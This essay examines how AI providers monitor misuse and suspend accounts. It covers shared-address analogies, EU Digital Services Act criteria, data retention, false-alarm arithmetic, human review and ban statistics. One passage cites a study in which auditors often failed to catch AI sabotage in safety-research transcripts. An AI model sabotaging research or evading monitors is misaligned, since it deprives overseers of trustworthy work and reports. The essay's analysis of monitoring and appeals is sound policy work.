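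In *One IP address, many users*, an October 2025 Cloudflare study, Giotsas and Fayed measured how websites treat IP addresses shared by many people. To recognise these addresses, they collected examples: more than 200,000 that internet providers shared among subscribers, 180,000 that belonged to VPNs and similar services, and close to 900,000 with a single subscriber. They found the first group partly by tracing the route from over 9,000 measuring devices to the internet, and partly by searching public records for labels such as "cgnat", an abbreviation for this kind of sharing. A classifier trained on 70% of the data correctly classified 98% of the rest. It relied heavily on variety, because a thousand unrelated people use more kinds of software and visit more kinds of website than one busy machine does.

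Cloudflare also scores each web request for how likely it is to come from a bot. By this score, the typical shared address looked no more bot-like than other addresses, and shared addresses on average looked less bot-like.

| | Addresses shared by subscribers | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of requests from bots | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean share of requests from bots | 7% | 13.1% |

The means differ because some of the other addresses carried only bot traffic, while bots made up less than 15% of the traffic on most shared addresses. Yet websites limited the shared addresses three times as often.

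These limits came from rules that Cloudflare's customers had set for their own websites. Cloudflare's bot detection, which scores each request, didn't show the same bias. The bias probably arose because the customers' rules counted requests per address. If a website allows each address 100 requests a minute and each visitor makes five, one visitor stays well under the limit, but 21 visitors sharing an address exceed it.

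Much of Africa, Central Asia and Southeast Asia relies on shared addresses, and in Africa more people share each one. The threefold figure counts addresses, so the difference in the number of people affected is probably much larger. The study doesn't show how many of the limits were mistakes, since a shared address can also carry real attacks.

Cloudflare's *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) describes an earlier remedy, a plan to raise the request limit for addresses that many people seem to share. The company chose a conservative increase because a higher limit also lets an attacker behind the address send more requests.

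### How far the comparison goes

When a business account has thousands of end users, they can all lose access because of a few people's requests, as with a shared address. This can happen when OpenAI withdraws a model from a whole organisation. The other users may not know which AI provider their app uses or what its other users have been doing.

A business can do much more about misuse of its account than an internet subscriber can do about misuse of a shared address, so suspending a business that ignores a warning is easier to justify than blocking the address. But the business's end users can do no more about the misuse than the subscribers can. Resold accounts are more like shared addresses, because the people behind them are strangers whom the provider can't tell apart.

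The comparison is weaker for a shared agent. Subscribers who share an IP address may have nothing in common except their internet provider, while everyone who uses an agent depends on the same model, instructions and perhaps memory. If the agent is faulty, restricting it for all of them isn't a mistake.

### What EU law requires before a suspension

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, has rules for suspending repeat offenders. In the final text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 23 covers people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson can see is illegal without any real analysis. A platform must warn them first and may suspend them only for a reasonable period. It has to judge each case individually and consider at least:

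- the number of violations in a given period
- their share of everything the person posted in that period
- how serious the violations and their consequences were
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell.

Article 23 wouldn't govern most decisions about AI agents, because it applies to online platforms, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) describes only certain features of Claude.ai as falling under the Act. Monitors also rarely have manifest evidence. But the four criteria would suit a suspicion record well.

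Judging accounts by the share of their requests that set off alerts, rather than by the number of alerts, matters most for heavy users. Suppose 0.1% of harmless requests set off a false alert. A software company sends 20,000 requests in a month and gets 20 alerts, while a new user sends 40 requests and gets 10. An innocent company of that size should expect 20 false alerts, whereas an innocent user with 40 requests should expect 0.04. Yet by number alone, the company looks twice as suspicious as the user.

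The share alone isn't enough either, because the new user could lower it from 25% to 0.1%, the same as the company's, by adding 9,960 harmless translations. The translations wouldn't make ten requests for other people's passwords any less serious, so it helps to consider how serious the violations are.

The fourth criterion, the user's intent, is especially useful when monitoring agents, because a provider that ignored it might suspend a user for serious violations that the agent committed without being asked.

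### The privacy cost of linking

To keep a record of people across sessions and accounts, a provider must store and link their data. If 1 in 10,000 users is a wrongdoer, a provider that does this for everyone links the histories of 9,999 innocent people for each wrongdoer. It can also link the wrong people. If two colleagues share a payment card, for example, a provider that bans every account connected with one of them may also ban the other.

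With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, arguing that a monitor can't detect misuse spread across many sessions if each session is deleted immediately. Many of its customers found this hard to accept, partly because of rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to prevent harm.

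Both companies have since developed ways to link activity without their staff reading it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that searches a customer's stored requests for patterns and gives OpenAI only the category and severity of anything it finds. Anthropic's system lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, and the customers' staff review the flags.

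These systems limit who sees the data, but software still reads and links it. Separate storage may also make it harder to notice a campaign spread across unrelated customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to deal with false alarms. A bank's own staff can probably clear them more accurately than Anthropic's could, because they know what each agent was supposed to do. But a dishonest customer might clear alarms about itself.

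OpenAI can still act against a customer, but it can't see the disputed requests unless the customer shares them. An innocent customer may therefore have to give up some privacy to win an appeal.

Companies in Europe also have to follow the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. RPC's *EDPB clarifies interplay between the Digital Services Act and the GDPR*, a law firm's summary of official guidelines, explains that duties under the Digital Services Act generally don't remove duties under the GDPR, so platforms still need a legal basis for each use of personal data that the Act requires. Platforms can collect less data by comparing payment cards and network addresses only among accounts that have already set off an alert. OpenAI offers some customers a similar option, keeping only the content that its classifiers flag. But a wrongdoer who divides the work finely enough may never set off the first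 alert.

### Making mistakes less costly

When a monitor raises 9,999 false alarms for every 90 correct ones, its first response should do very little harm to an innocent user. A one-minute check on each flagged user would delay the innocent ones by about 167 hours in total, while a week's suspension would lock them out for a total of about 192 years.

The first response to an alarm can also be to gather better evidence. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would flag 81 of the 90 misbehaving agents and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be right. In practice the gain would be smaller, because language models' errors are correlated. Asking the user what the task was for may be more useful than asking another model.

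Users need to know about mild penalties too. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to notify users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. A downgrade is much milder than a ban, but users who don't know about it can't challenge it and may blame their own instructions for the poor result.

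Human review is a common safeguard before a severe penalty, but people make mistakes too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors flagged 30 of 55 cases with sabotage and 17 of 49 without it. At those rates, if only 1% of cases involved sabotage, 1.6% of their flags would be right. If a reviewer with the same error rates confirmed one of the monitor's alarms, the chance that the alarm was right would rise from 0.9% to only about 1.4%. Many other cases should be easier to review, since sabotaged research can be very hard to recognise. The auditors might also have flagged fewer cases if they had not been told to assume that half were sabotaged.

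Reviewers would also need about 2,500 hours to check the monitor's 10,089 alarms at 15 minutes each. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts the staff can handle. That is a sensible way to decide what to review, but most of those alerts could still be false.

Weak evidence should expire even if nobody reviews it. If 1% of tasks trigger a false alert, an innocent user who runs 20 tasks a month gets about one every five months. A permanent record would contain ten of these alerts after a little over four years, while a 30-day record would rarely contain more than one. Confirmed violations can reasonably stay on the record for longer.

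Expiry can also hurt innocent users if it removes the evidence they need for an appeal. The Digital Services Act gives a platform's users at least six months to complain, but a log kept for 30 days would be gone long before then. A provider should keep the evidence behind each penalty until the time for appeals has passed, and delete the rest on schedule.

The Act's other rules on complaints would also suit AI providers. A platform has to give its reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Complaints are free, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions on them. The user can take the dispute to an independent body. Its decision isn't binding, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. After a warning, the platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send baseless ones, which would help against someone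 with thousands of fake accounts.

If the suspicion record covers a group, the reasons given for a decision should identify that group. Suppose an AI provider suspends Omar because the company's account has too many suspicion points, most of them from Dana's work. Omar can't get the decision reversed by showing that his backup job was harmless.

Some lockouts don't involve any accusation. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reports that Anthropic locked accounts after malware stole the users' login sessions. The lock protects the owner, who mainly needs a quick way back in. Even after a ban for misuse, Anthropic lets people with individual accounts log in to export their data, which makes a mistaken ban less damaging.

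A provider can often help innocent users most by restricting less than the record covers. In the example with 1,000 businesses, if the provider could identify the users behind the alarms, it could suspend only them, and about 500 innocent people would lose access instead of 19,750. Otherwise, it could still restrict a single capability.

### The missing figures

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses. The earlier figures in this table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

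| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Decisions reversed | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |

These figures leave the number of mistaken bans very uncertain. If the appeals in 2026 were a representative sample, about 1.2 million of that half-year's bans were wrong. If every innocent user appealed and won, only about 42,000 were wrong. The first estimate is probably too high, because someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The second is probably too low, because some innocent users give up. The totals also combine bans for misuse with bans on other grounds, such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

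Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by reason or by what the suspicion was attached to. The Digital Services Act wouldn't provide that breakdown either, because it requires platforms to publish the number of complaints and reversals, and of suspensions for repeated misuse, but not whether the decision was based on a record about one user, an organisation or a cluster of accounts.

Reversal rates for each type of key would help show which records produce the most mistakes, but providers should also publish how many people each mistake affected. Suppose a provider suspends 10,000 individual users and is wrong about 4% of them, which harms 400 people. If it also suspends 100 organisations with 500 users each and is wrong about 2% of them, those two mistakes harm 1,000 people, even though the error rate is lower.

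Because people who appeal aren't a random sample, providers should also review some penalties that nobody challenged. A random sample of 1,000 penalties for each type of key would be enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, if reviewers could reliably recognise mistakes. For organisations, reviewers would also need to count the innocent users who lost access, even when the suspension was justified.
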